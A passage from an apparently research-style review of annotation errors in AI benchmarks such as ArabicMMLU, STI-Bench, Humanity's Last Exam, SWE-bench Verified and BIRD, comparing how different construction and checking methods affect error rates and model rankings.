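However, the check could not have found the badly damaged subjects that QIMMA's audit reported. A random sample of 100 questions has about a four-in-five chance of including none from a subject with 30 questions. Checking ten questions from every subject would have taken four times the work but would almost certainly have exposed a subject in which most questions were bad.

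The collection procedure gives little support to the idea that preprocessing ruined those subjects. Koto and colleagues describe the same procedure for all 40 subjects. Hand copying is also less likely than automatic conversion to garble a whole file, though a bad website or a careless worker could still introduce errors. The instructions should have prevented some of the faults that AlQadi and colleagues found across the Arabic benchmarks, such as references to missing tables. If ArabicMMLU has those faults, either a worker ignored the instructions or a later step lost the material. A later step could have done so, because the version that AlQadi and colleagues audited has 412 fewer questions than the published one.

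### Labelling rules and copied errors

Makers of a new benchmark often save money by taking questions and answer keys from an old one, or by using a simple rule to decide which answer is correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors from both practices in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items in total. Four are preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a prompt, and three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science.

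Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each item from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Land and Bikel used answers from 114 models and this formula for the chance that a model's answer matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c allows for guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the answer key, and it should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models tend to match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fitted better.

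The analysis flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it could fit, or about 5%. A language model judge classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or as having no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. The judge may make some of the same mistakes as the models it was checking. The table shows some of the benchmarks' subsets and the rules that set their answer keys.

| Subset | Items | How the key was set | Flagged |
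|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat (hard) | 360 | An original response beats a copy with inserted errors; the original is short and the copy detailed | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 112 | A program checks which response meets a constraint | 21% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 102 | The key comes from MMLU-Pro | 14% |
| RM-Bench, chat (normal) | 371 | An original response beats a copy with inserted errors | 13% |
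| RM-Bench, mathematics (hard) | 1,415 | The final answer matches the key in MATH | 3% |
| GSM-MC | 1,317 | The final answer comes from GSM8K | Under 1% |

A rule can reward a response that follows its wording but defeats its purpose. The program for precise instructions checks one constraint in the prompt, so a response can meet that constraint but answer the question worse. In RM-Bench's hard chat items, the original response is so short that the detailed copy may be more useful despite its inserted errors. Some of the flagged 32% may be false alarms, though. If strong models tend to choose longer responses, they will choose against a correct key, and the method will flag that item.

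Copying can carry errors through several benchmarks. Gema and colleagues point out that MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, still contains errors from the original. JudgeBench took answer keys from MMLU-Pro, and its makers' automatic checks did not remove all the faulty ones. Land and Bikel found reasoning errors from GSM8K in later benchmarks, sometimes repeated across many generated variants of one question.

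GSM-MC's low rate doesn't conflict with the 9% of GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues found defective, because nearly all of those had faulty wording rather than only a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel's method finds keys that contradict strong models' answers, so it can miss an ambiguous question if most models' answers fit the intended meaning.

In these benchmarks, larger subsets usually had a smaller share of flagged items. No subset with more than 1,000 items had more than 6% flagged, and the six with the highest shares all had fewer than 400 items. Most of the large subsets consist of mathematics problems with a single final answer, so the labelling rule is a more likely explanation than size.

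Copied keys may also affect rankings. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that rates other models' responses, matched 78% of the suspect keys in the preference benchmarks, while similar models matched 38%. That gap is wide enough to reverse a ranking on a benchmark with many errors. The model may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which because its training data is not public.

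### Computing answers from existing data

Some benchmarks generate both questions and answers from measurements. STI-Bench has 2,064 five-option questions about more than 300 videos. They ask, for example, how far a car moved or where a table was relative to the camera. Its makers calculated the answers from three public datasets that record the positions of objects and cameras. Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculations in *RESTI* and found several errors, each repeated throughout a group of questions.

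One group asks for the position of an object in ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scans. ScanNet gives object positions in one coordinate system and camera positions in another. Finding an object's position relative to the camera therefore takes two conversions:

position from camera = P⁻¹ × A⁻¹ × annotated position

A⁻¹ converts the annotated position to the coordinate system of the original scan, and P⁻¹ converts the result to the camera's coordinate system. The released answers match a calculation that omits A⁻¹. They place objects a median of 2.61 metres from the nearest real one, and one white table is placed 9.15 metres from where it should be. When both conversions are applied, the median error is 6 millimetres.

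Questions about how far the camera turned have a similar fault. The makers measured the angle in a vertical plane, which mixes in the camera's tilt, instead of parallel to the floor. In a third group of questions, about the position of a moving vehicle's camera, Sun and colleagues kept 121 answers for repair, and 90 of them came from the wrong moment in the video.

Sun and colleagues left 652 of the 2,064 answers unchanged and corrected 547. They excluded 282 questions because no single answer could be established. They recalculated the other 583 answers after adding a missing definition or correcting a wrong one. The error rate is 40% if only corrections and exclusions count as errors, and 68% if all the recalculated answers count too. Both rates depend on the underlying measurements being right, which Sun and colleagues did not check.

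The rule for creating wrong options also made questions easier to guess. On 1,129 questions with numerical answers, always choosing the middle number scores 46.9%, while random guessing scores 20%, probably because the makers placed wrong options on both sides of the right one. A model can therefore answer many of these questions correctly without watching the video, even where the answer key is correct.

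### Translation and machine-written items

Teams working in smaller languages often translate an English benchmark by machine or have a language model write questions. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve benchmarks used for Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, rated a random sample of items from each benchmark as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The samples were 250 items from the largest benchmark and a tenth of the items from each of the others. A flawed item might only have a spelling mistake, so the share of severely flawed items is closer to an error rate.

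| Benchmark | Items | How it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-IS | 9,368 | Machine translation | None valid, almost all severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA-IS | 5,004 | Written by a language model | Under half valid |
| ARC-Challenge-IS (Miðeind) | 1,119 | Machine translation with Icelandic names | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| ARC-IS (EuroEval) | 1,116 | Machine translation | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
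| WinoGrande-IS | 1,088 | Human translation, adapted for Iceland | None severely flawed |
| MMLU-IS | 277 | Machine translation | Under 10% valid |

The smallest benchmark in the table is almost as bad as the largest, though the raters saw only 28 of its items. The two versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions, make the best comparison. They are nearly the same size, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both, yet one has five times the share of severely flawed items. One item in the worse version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. The makers must have used the model or treated its output differently.

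Adapting a translation can introduce new errors. The better ARC version replaces foreign names with Icelandic ones, so Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson in a question about his method for treating milk. None of the raters judged any HellaSwag-IS item valid, although they often disagreed about how serious a flaw was. They knew which benchmarks were machine-made, which may have made them stricter.

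A benchmark's own description of its construction can also be wrong. The Belebele paper, which introduced a reading test in many languages, reports that expert translators worked without machine translation. But in the Icelandic version, an answer option that should name the country Turkey uses the word for the bird, and Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that some translators used machine translation anyway. A study that classified benchmarks from their papers alone would count Belebele as human-translated.

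Rules that work in one language can also fail in another. ScaLA tests whether a model can recognise ungrammatical sentences, which its makers produce by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. They checked a sample of the results in Danish but not in Icelandic, where some of the altered sentences are still grammatical. Some of the supposedly correct sentences are faulty as well. They come from parliamentary transcripts, where a note that the Speaker has rung the bell can interrupt a sentence.

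AlQadi and colleagues found many awkward translations in two sets of coding problems that 3LM's makers had translated into Arabic. They edited 145 of the 164 prompts in HumanEval+ (88%) and 308 of the 378 in MBPP+ (81%). Many of the edits only made the Arabic more natural or the punctuation consistent, so these figures are not error rates. Others, such as stating whether a range includes its endpoints, could change whether a model passes. AlQadi and colleagues don't report how many edits were of each kind, and they left the solutions and tests unchanged.

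### Documents collected for another purpose

RVL-CDIP is the standard test of whether a model can sort scanned pages by type. It has 400,000 pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. The pages come from about seven million documents that American tobacco companies released because of lawsuits. Lawyers had gathered the documents as evidence, and indexers labelled them afterwards. The benchmark's makers warned that some labels were missing or wrong and that the categories overlapped, but they published no category definitions.

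Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had to define the categories before they could count errors. They reviewed all 400,000 pages and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The error rate ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Every category has about 25,000 pages, so category size can't explain this twentyfold difference. Where a category had no clear boundary, some of the errors depend on the definitions they chose.

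The archive also contains many copies of the same documents. About 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. The share is nearly the same for the validation pages, which are used to tune models, so the duplicates were probably in the collection before the makers divided it. Most pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits. A classifier that sees only features of those codes gets 69% of the categories right, and one leading model loses 11 points when the codes are removed.

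The best reported score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, although a model that classified every page correctly should score only 89.5%, because 10.5% of the labels are wrong. To reach 98.8%, a model has to match at least 89% of the wrong labels, which it could not do if the mistakes were random. The training pages come from the same archive and have the same kinds of mistakes, so a model can learn them, and the duplicates make this easier.

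### Why adding items doesn't lower the rate

Suppose that a benchmark's items come from several sources or rules. Let w₁ be the share of items from the first source and r₁ the share of those that are defective, and so on for the others. The error rate is then:

e = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The formula does not include the number of items, so doubling the items in every MMLU subject from equally good sources would leave the benchmark's error rate at 6.5%. Removing professional law would lower it to 5.1%.

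Correcting one processing error can repair many items at once. Restoring a missing conversion fixed the object positions in 179 of STI-Bench's questions, and no reviewer had to locate the objects by eye. Scattered typing mistakes, however, have to be corrected one item at a time.

Size can still affect the error rate indirectly, by changing the mix of sources. A team that needs 50,000 questions may run out of good exams and turn to flashcards, machine translation or automatic labels. But if the extra items come from a reliable source, such as mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, the error rate falls as the benchmark grows.

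## How answers are written and checked, and what that does to error rates

Two benchmarks built from the same textbooks or software projects can have very different error rates, depending on who writes the answers and who checks them. Checkers may get five minutes for each item or an hour. The makers may pay for questions that other experts can answer or for questions that models can't. When two checkers disagree, the makers can discard the item, take a vote or let the pair discuss it. The evidence on these choices is observational, because nobody assigned the procedures at random. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, subject and how their makers selected the final items.

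### Three sets of expert questions

GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and SuperGPQA ask graduate-level or research-level questions. Wang and colleagues ran their automated auditor on all three, and the table shows how often it found a major defect, one that makes a question impossible to pass fairly.

| Benchmark | Items | Examined | With a major defect | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 198 | 5 | 2.5% |
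| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 500 | 137 | 27.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 500 | 142 | 28.4% |

Benchmark size is a poor explanation for the differences in error rates. SuperGPQA, the largest set, has the highest rate, but it is more than ten times as large as HLE and its rate is only one point higher, which is well within sampling error. Nearly all of the increase is between GPQA Diamond and HLE, whose makers rewarded and checked their question writers in very different ways.

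For GPQA, released in 2023, David Rein and colleagues hired people who had doctorates or were studying for them to write four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other experts in the same field answered each question and commented on it, and the writer could revise it after the first review. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted use of the web, and spent more than half an hour each on average. Writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and when the outsiders didn't. GPQA Diamond keeps 198 of the 546 questions. On these, both experts chose the keyed answer, or in some cases accepted it afterwards and explained their own mistake, and most of the outsiders answered incorrectly.

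*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected its questions through a contest with a $500,000 prize fund, offering $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. A question went to human reviewers only if leading models had failed to answer it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored it and suggested changes, and the organisers and a group of trusted reviewers made the final selection. Reviewers did not have to confirm that the answer was right. If checking the author's reasoning would take more than five minutes, they could skip the full check and judge only whether the question followed the guidelines.

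Keeping only questions on which experts match the answer key lowers the share of wrong keys, while keeping only questions that models get wrong raises it. Suppose a team has 1,000 draft questions, of which 100 have wrong keys. Two experts each reach the keyed answer on 70% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones. If the team keeps only questions on which both experts match the key, it has 441 sound questions and 1 faulty one. If it instead keeps only the questions that models get wrong, and models fail on 20% of the sound questions and all of the faulty ones, it has 180 sound questions and 100 faulty ones, so more than a third have wrong keys.

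The numbers in that example are invented, but HLE's filter was about as severe. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to produce about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers then had to find the wrong answer keys among questions that often took far longer than five minutes to check. GPQA also selected questions that people outside the field got wrong, which favours faulty questions. But a faulty question still had to get past two experts who had worked out their own answers.

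GPQA Diamond has an advantage partly because Rein and colleagues left out nearly two-thirds of their questions, and Wang and colleagues audited only the remaining ones. GPQA also covers only three sciences, while HLE ranges from mathematics to classics. The auditor's ability may matter too. Leading models' answers now match the answer key on most of GPQA Diamond, so an auditor built on such a model can confirm those answers more easily than HLE's.

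SuperGPQA has questions from 285 graduate disciplines. Experts chose textbooks and exercise websites as sources. Less specialised annotators then turned the material into multiple-choice questions with the help of language models, which also supplied wrong options. Automatic checks and models flagged suspicious questions for experts to review. Giving every question two full expert reviews, as in GPQA, would have taken more than 53,000 reviews. The questions have almost ten options on average, and each extra option is another chance for a second correct answer.

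### Rechecking Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI, which created HLE with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, finalized the benchmark at 2,500 questions in April 2025. Many errors remained, even though the makers had already removed those that the public reported for a reward, along with questions that a web search could answer.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its agent searched the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, and independent specialists also assessed answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer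 is oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting less than about a thousandth of a second, and theory predicts that it would be a reactive solid. A question like this easily passes screening that keeps only the questions models get wrong, because a well-informed answerer has good reason to choose a different answer.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* links the errors to the few minutes reviewers spent on each question. Ríos emphasises the rule that models had to fail each question. Both probably contributed, but the audit can't separate their effects because every question in HLE went through the same procedure.

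Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers when several reviewers considered each question. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. They argue that a single reviewer is often mistaken, because a colleague may know of a decades-old paper that confirms the answer. HLE's makers have an interest in the lower figure, but the argument is sound for questions this specialised. The questions and reviewers were the same under both rules, so the seven-point difference shows the effect of how disagreement is handled.

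Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full, then passed disputed questions between the students, the authors and the organisers until they agreed. They had already used an earlier sample of 200 to find common faults and removed similar questions. With a sample of 200, the estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

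*HLE-Verified* used a stricter rule, and its reviewers passed only 668 questions unchanged. A question passed only if the problem was complete and consistent, the answer was correct down to its units and format, and no serious ambiguity remained. This rule excludes from the clean set many questions that Phan and colleagues would count as agreed.

HLE's makers now also maintain HLE-Rolling, which they keep correcting, and have released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis includes HLE-Diamond among the current tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* and puts HLE and GPQA Diamond under "legacy evaluations". Neither this adoption nor the smaller size is evidence of a low error rate. HLE-Diamond should have a lower error rate than HLE if its makers chose questions by having experts solve them again, and running the same audit on HLE and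 HLE-Diamond would measure the difference.

### Coding tasks from public repositories

The SWE-bench family gives a closer comparison, because its benchmarks all turn real software repairs into tasks. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, usually the report a user filed. The grader runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own repair. Those tests may require details that are missing from the description, such as the name of a new function.

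| Benchmark | Tasks | Examined | Major defect | Only minor defects | Human work on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 500 | 4.2% | 7.2% | Three developers rated every task |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 731 | 11.6% | 19.4% | People rewrote descriptions and added requirements |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 200 | 21.0% | 17.0% | Expert annotators screened candidates |
| SWE-bench-Live | 1,887 | 200 | 35.0% | 18.5% | Largely automatic collection |

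The rates are from Wang and colleagues' counts. For the two larger benchmarks, sampling error is about 6 or 7 points either way, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 with the researchers who made SWE-bench. It hired 93 developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers separately rated each task on how well the problem was specified and whether the tests could reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one developer's serious objection was enough to exclude a task. This removed 68% of the tasks, about the same proportion that GPQA's makers left out of GPQA Diamond. A majority vote would have kept more tasks, including any whose fault only one developer had noticed.

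Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere built SWE-bench-Live to collect recent problem reports and set up working environments automatically, so that they could keep adding tasks. Models are less likely to have seen the solutions to new tasks in training, but no team of developers reads each task as closely as OpenAI's did.

Among these four benchmarks, the larger ones have higher error rates. SWE-bench Multilingual, with 300 tasks and an error rate of 4.0%, also fits this pattern. The probability of five benchmarks falling in this order by chance is 1 in 120, but these five were not chosen at random, and size and error rate are unrelated across coding benchmarks as a whole. Within this family, screening may explain both size and error rate. SWE-bench Verified is small because its developers rejected two-thirds of the tasks they read, and SWE-bench-Live is large because adding a task takes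 little human work.

Screening doesn't fully explain the differences in error rates, either. Multi-SWE-bench's 68 expert annotators rejected a third of its 2,456 candidates, leaving 1,632, yet its error rate is five times Verified's. OpenAI's developers rejected two-thirds of the candidates for Verified. Multi-SWE-bench also draws its tasks from different projects, in seven programming languages other than Python. Language alone probably isn't the cause, since SWE-bench Multilingual also spans many languages. But the projects, the age of the problem reports and the difficulty of the repairs all vary across the SWE-bench family, and any of these could affect how often a description omits something the tests require.

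### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the most carefully screened of these benchmarks, still had faults that its reviewers missed. In 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's engineers had examined 138 tasks that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every other task is sound.

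In one of OpenAI's examples, from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function that the problem description doesn't mention, so an agent can pass only by guessing the name the original developer gave it. In another, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover all three problems the developers fixed, but the description mentions only one. Wang and colleagues report that their auditor independently found a major defect in both tasks.

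OpenAI's minimum of 16% is four times the auditor's 4.2%. OpenAI's engineers knew which tasks strong models kept failing and could look at what the failed solutions had done. The auditor read only the task files, and the developers who screened the benchmark in 2024 also had no large collection of strong solutions to compare with the tests. An unfair test is hard to recognise by reading it beside the one repair it was written to accept, but it becomes obvious when ten different working repairs fail. Because the engineers examined tasks that models kept failing, the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, most of which models solve.

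OpenAI's second reason was that the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. Screening for defects could not have prevented this. The benchmark's tasks come from popular public projects, so rising scores partly reflected exposure to them during training.

### When two rounds of checking aren't enough

Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a model can turn an ordinary question into a correct query in SQL, a language for querying databases. Annotators write each question and a reference query, and the grader compares the results of the reference query with those of the model's query. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two of the best-known of these benchmarks and found errors in more than half of the items they examined.

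BIRD and Spider 2.0 had both been checked more than most benchmarks. For BIRD, two annotators worked on each item independently, and an expert reviewed the result. Spider 2.0 corrected 45% of its examples in one round of validation and 5% in the next. This steep drop seems to indicate that few errors were left.

Jin and Zhu's audit had three stages. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model first examined each item, running up to 30 rounds of its own queries on the database, and wrote a report. Two of the researchers then separately checked every item the agent flagged as wrong or ambiguous, and the whole team of four discussed any disagreement. Finally, the team searched by hand for more items with the same kinds of error.

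| Benchmark | Items audited | Error rate | Agent's reports that the experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 52.8% | 83% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 62.8% | 89% |

Only these 121 of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 items have public reference queries, so the rate for the rest could be different. SQL experts at Arcwise had earlier audited BIRD Mini-Dev and found 161 faulty items, or 32.3%. The agent caught 85.7% of those and many that Arcwise had missed. Jin and Zhu also count ambiguous questions as errors, and models may answer some of those as the annotators intended, so a model doesn't necessarily lose a point on every faulty item.

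The errors they describe show how annotators could miss so many. A question in Spider 2.0-Snow is about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The reference query gives the two numbers in that order to a function that expects longitude first, so it searches north-western Ukraine. A BIRD question is about school enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a "K-12" column, which includes kindergarten. Both queries run without error messages and return plausible results, so a second annotator who knows no more about map functions or American schools than the first will approve them too. The agent probably caught these errors because it tests each part of a query against the data.

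To see how the errors affected rankings, Jin and Zhu took 100 random items from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and corrected the questions, background notes and queries. They then ran all 16 open-source agents from BIRD's leaderboard on both versions. Scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms, and some agents moved as many as nine places. CHESS, one of the agents, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

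Sampling error alone doesn't account for the changes in ranking, although a score near 70% on 100 items has a standard error of almost 5 points. The ranking on the uncorrected 100 items correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, so the sample preserved the original order fairly well. After correction, the ranking correlated at only 0.32 with the original ranking on the same 100 items, which is too low to distinguish from zero with 16 agents. At an error rate above 50%, defects can in principle reverse a gap of any size between two agents' scores.

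The new ranking may be biased toward agents that interpret questions as o3 does, because the annotators could check and then adopt revised queries that the o3-based agent suggested. The study's evidence that the old order was unreliable is stronger than its evidence that CHESS is the best of the 16.

### Experts, crowd workers and models on the same items

Comparisons between benchmarks always mix the effect of annotation with differences in the material. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, avoided much of this by having experts, crowd workers and models label examples from the same datasets. They used four datasets from TRUE, a collection for testing whether one text is factually consistent with another. In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text is "She is the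 nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", and the experts changed it to "consistent".

Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each dataset and had four language models label them, each with four differently worded prompts. Two of the researchers then labelled the disputed examples without seeing the original label or the models' answer.

| Dataset | Task | Label error rate | Agreement that the original annotators had reported |
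|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 21.2% | 0.70 |
| MNBM | Summaries | 16.9% | 0.70 |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 8.1% | 0.71 |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 6.2% | 94.7% (raw) |

The first three agreement figures are on scales where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They are almost identical, yet BEGIN's error rate is more than twice VitaminC's. Annotators can agree because they make the same mistakes, so a published agreement figure is a poor substitute for checking the labels.

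The two experts initially agreed on 75.7% of 222 contested examples, or 0.49 when corrected for chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 93.2%, or 0.85 when corrected for chance. Most of the labels that changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had spotted a discrepancy that the other had overlooked. A vote between the two would have been a tie, and a larger panel might have outvoted the one who spotted the discrepancy.

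The crowd workers did far worse. Nahum and colleagues recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had three workers label each of 400 examples. The researchers rejected careless work and had others redo it, but the workers' agreement was still only 0.07, barely above chance. Where all three workers called a text consistent, both the original label and the experts' final label were "inconsistent" 37.9% of the time. Workers who labelled more examples were more accurate, but most stopped after a few. These workers had minimal qualifications and no training, so the result doesn't apply to selected and trained crowd workers.

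The 1,200 crowd labels cost $572, about 48 cents each, and took several rounds of reviewing and rejecting. A GPT-4 label cost less than a cent. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 also gave consistent answers when the prompt was reworded, with agreement of 0.71 and 0.75. These figures aren't comparable with agreement between two people, because a model that misunderstands a task in the same way under four prompts will still give perfectly consistent answers.

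The models were most useful for finding examples that needed an expert. When they were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the experts agreed over two-thirds of the time. But as in Vendrow and colleagues' audit, nobody reviewed the labels that the models accepted, so the error rates are probably too low and the models' accuracy is somewhat overstated.

Subject to that reservation, the corrected labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the team had trained on other examples from the same four datasets, fell from second to eighth. On the measure used for the ranking, all seven general-purpose models scored higher with the corrected labels, while both models trained on the datasets scored lower. Those two models had apparently learned the annotators' mistakes, as the larger ImageNet classifiers had.

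### Quality control in multiple-choice benchmarks

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI benchmarks the rules that schools and universities have long used for writing multiple-choice questions. Its survey of 39 multiple-choice datasets found no reported quality control for nine of them (23%). Some of the nine may have been checked anyway, but users have no way to tell.

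Balepur and colleagues' software, BenchMarker, uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw: questions that appear word for word online, answer options that give the answer away, and violations of 19 rules for writing questions. They ran it on twelve benchmarks made in different ways. Four consist of student exam questions, and five consist of questions written by crowd workers. HellaSwag is machine-generated, TruthfulQA's authors wrote its questions themselves, and SuperGPQA combines the work of experts and models.

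Writing flaws were more common in crowdsourced and machine-generated questions than in exams, and every HellaSwag question broke at least two of the question-writing rules. This may be because trained question writers produce better items, but exams also differ from the other benchmarks in subject and purpose. Most of the crowdsourced sets test common sense, where several options are often defensible, while two of the four exam sets test mathematics.

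These flaw rates aren't error rates, because a question can break some of the rules and still have a single correct answer. Examples are the rules that forbid "none of the above" and require numerical options to be in order. Other rules, such as the one requiring a single right option, do concern validity. Models scored lower on questions with several writing flaws, and removing flawed questions changed the ranking of models more than removing random ones did, so at least some of the flaws mattered.

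The judge models also make many mistakes. Balepur and colleagues tested 23 of them against human judgments of questions from AI benchmarks. The best model matched the human judgments 82% of the time when deciding whether a question followed a writing rule. A judge that never reported a flaw would have matched 74% of the time, because most questions follow most rules. One researcher made nearly all of the human judgments, and a second checked a sample and agreed more than 80% of the time. The team avoided crowd workers because earlier research had found that these workers disagreed with experts about question quality a quarter of the time.

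Fixing one flaw in a benchmark can introduce another. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write additional wrong options so that guessing would succeed less often. Accuracy fell, as intended, but Balepur and colleagues found that some of the new options were too implausible for anyone to choose and others were correct, which gave the question a second right answer. Lower accuracy could therefore mean that a question is harder or that its key now rejects a correct answer, so new options need the same checking as new questions.

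## How far a published error rate can be trusted

Every comparison of size and construction so far depends on an auditor's count of bad items. If two teams audit the same benchmarks and get very different error rates, a gap between two benchmarks may come from the auditors rather than the items. The Arabic benchmarks allow a direct test because in 2026 the team behind the Jais 3 family of language models audited seven of the benchmarks that AlQadi and colleagues had screened for QIMMA, along with eight other sets.

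### A second audit of the Arabic benchmarks

For each benchmark, *Jais 3* audited every item that at least one of the strongest models in its comparison got wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol separately reviewed the question, options and answer key for each item. They rated a fault "solvable" if the item still had a clearly correct answer that matched the key, and "significant" if the fault prevented reliable answering or scoring. The team removed an item only if all three judges found a significant fault, but the judges did not have to agree on what the fault was.

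The team removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. For about half of them, at least two judges blamed a wrong answer key. One ArabicMMLU question gives the number of NATO members as 15, although the alliance now has 32. In an Arabic translation of GSM8K, a child copies out the alphabet several times, and the keyed answer of 130 is based on the 26-letter English alphabet. The Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, so a reader of the translation would answer 140.

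Like Vendrow and colleagues' review, the method can't find defects in items where every selected model's answer matches the key. The removal rate therefore also depends on the benchmark's difficulty. If the selected models all match the key on the same 95% of a benchmark's items, the audit can remove at most 5%, however many are defective.

| Benchmark | Items, QIMMA | Discarded, QIMMA | Items, Jais 3 | Removed, Jais 3 | Jais 3 rate ÷ QIMMA rate |
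|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAraBench | 4,960 | 0.67% | 4,927 | 18.2% | 27 |
| ArabicMMLU | 14,163 | 3.08% | 14,455 | 5.3% | 1.7 |
| PalmX | 3,001 | 0.83% | 985 | 3.8% | 4.5 |
| FannOrFlop | 6,984 | 0.62% | 6,984 | 3.3% | 5.3 |
| GAT | 13,986 | 0.01% | 7,017 | 2.8% | About 400 |
| ArabCulture | 3,482 | 0.20% | 3,482 | 2.1% | 10 |
| AraDiCE-Culture | 180 | 0% | 180 | 0.6% | – |

The later audit found a higher error rate on all seven benchmarks, but the two audits put the benchmarks in a similar order. The rank correlation between their rates is 0.86, which random shuffling would produce only about 1% of the time.

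The two audits disagree partly because they checked different material. The Jais team used only the Islamic part of PalmX and the mathematics part of GAT. It also used a multiple-choice version of FannOrFlop, and the judges attributed 42% of the faults in that version to the answer options. AlQadi and colleagues audited the free-text version for QIMMA, which has no answer options. ArabCulture is the best comparison because both teams started with the same number of multiple-choice items. The QIMMA audit discarded 7 of them and the Jais audit discarded 73.

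### Four estimates for one medical benchmark

The Jais audit started with 4,927 MedAraBench items, the number left after QIMMA discarded 33. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, reached the same number without judging any content. The released test file has 4,959 rows, and Mariya dropped 32: one with an empty question, 21 whose answer was not an option letter, and ten whose answer pointed to an empty option. QIMMA's discards were probably these same broken rows, which a short script could have found, although matching totals don't prove that the lists match.

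If so, the Jais team found 896 significant faults among items that QIMMA's audit had passed. Together the two audits rejected 929 of 4,960 items, or 18.7%.

*MedAraBench* (Abu-Daoud, Kharouf and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark, had also checked a sample of 378 test questions, each rated by two clinicians with more than 20 years' experience. One criterion was medical accuracy, meaning that the question, options and key reflect current medical evidence. On this criterion, 28% of the ratings were low, and the clinicians agreed on 82% of the questions. About 19% of the questions were therefore rated inaccurate by both clinicians, and about 37% by at least one. The 19% is close to the Jais figure, but it has a margin of error of 4 points, and an outdated question can still have one defensible answer.

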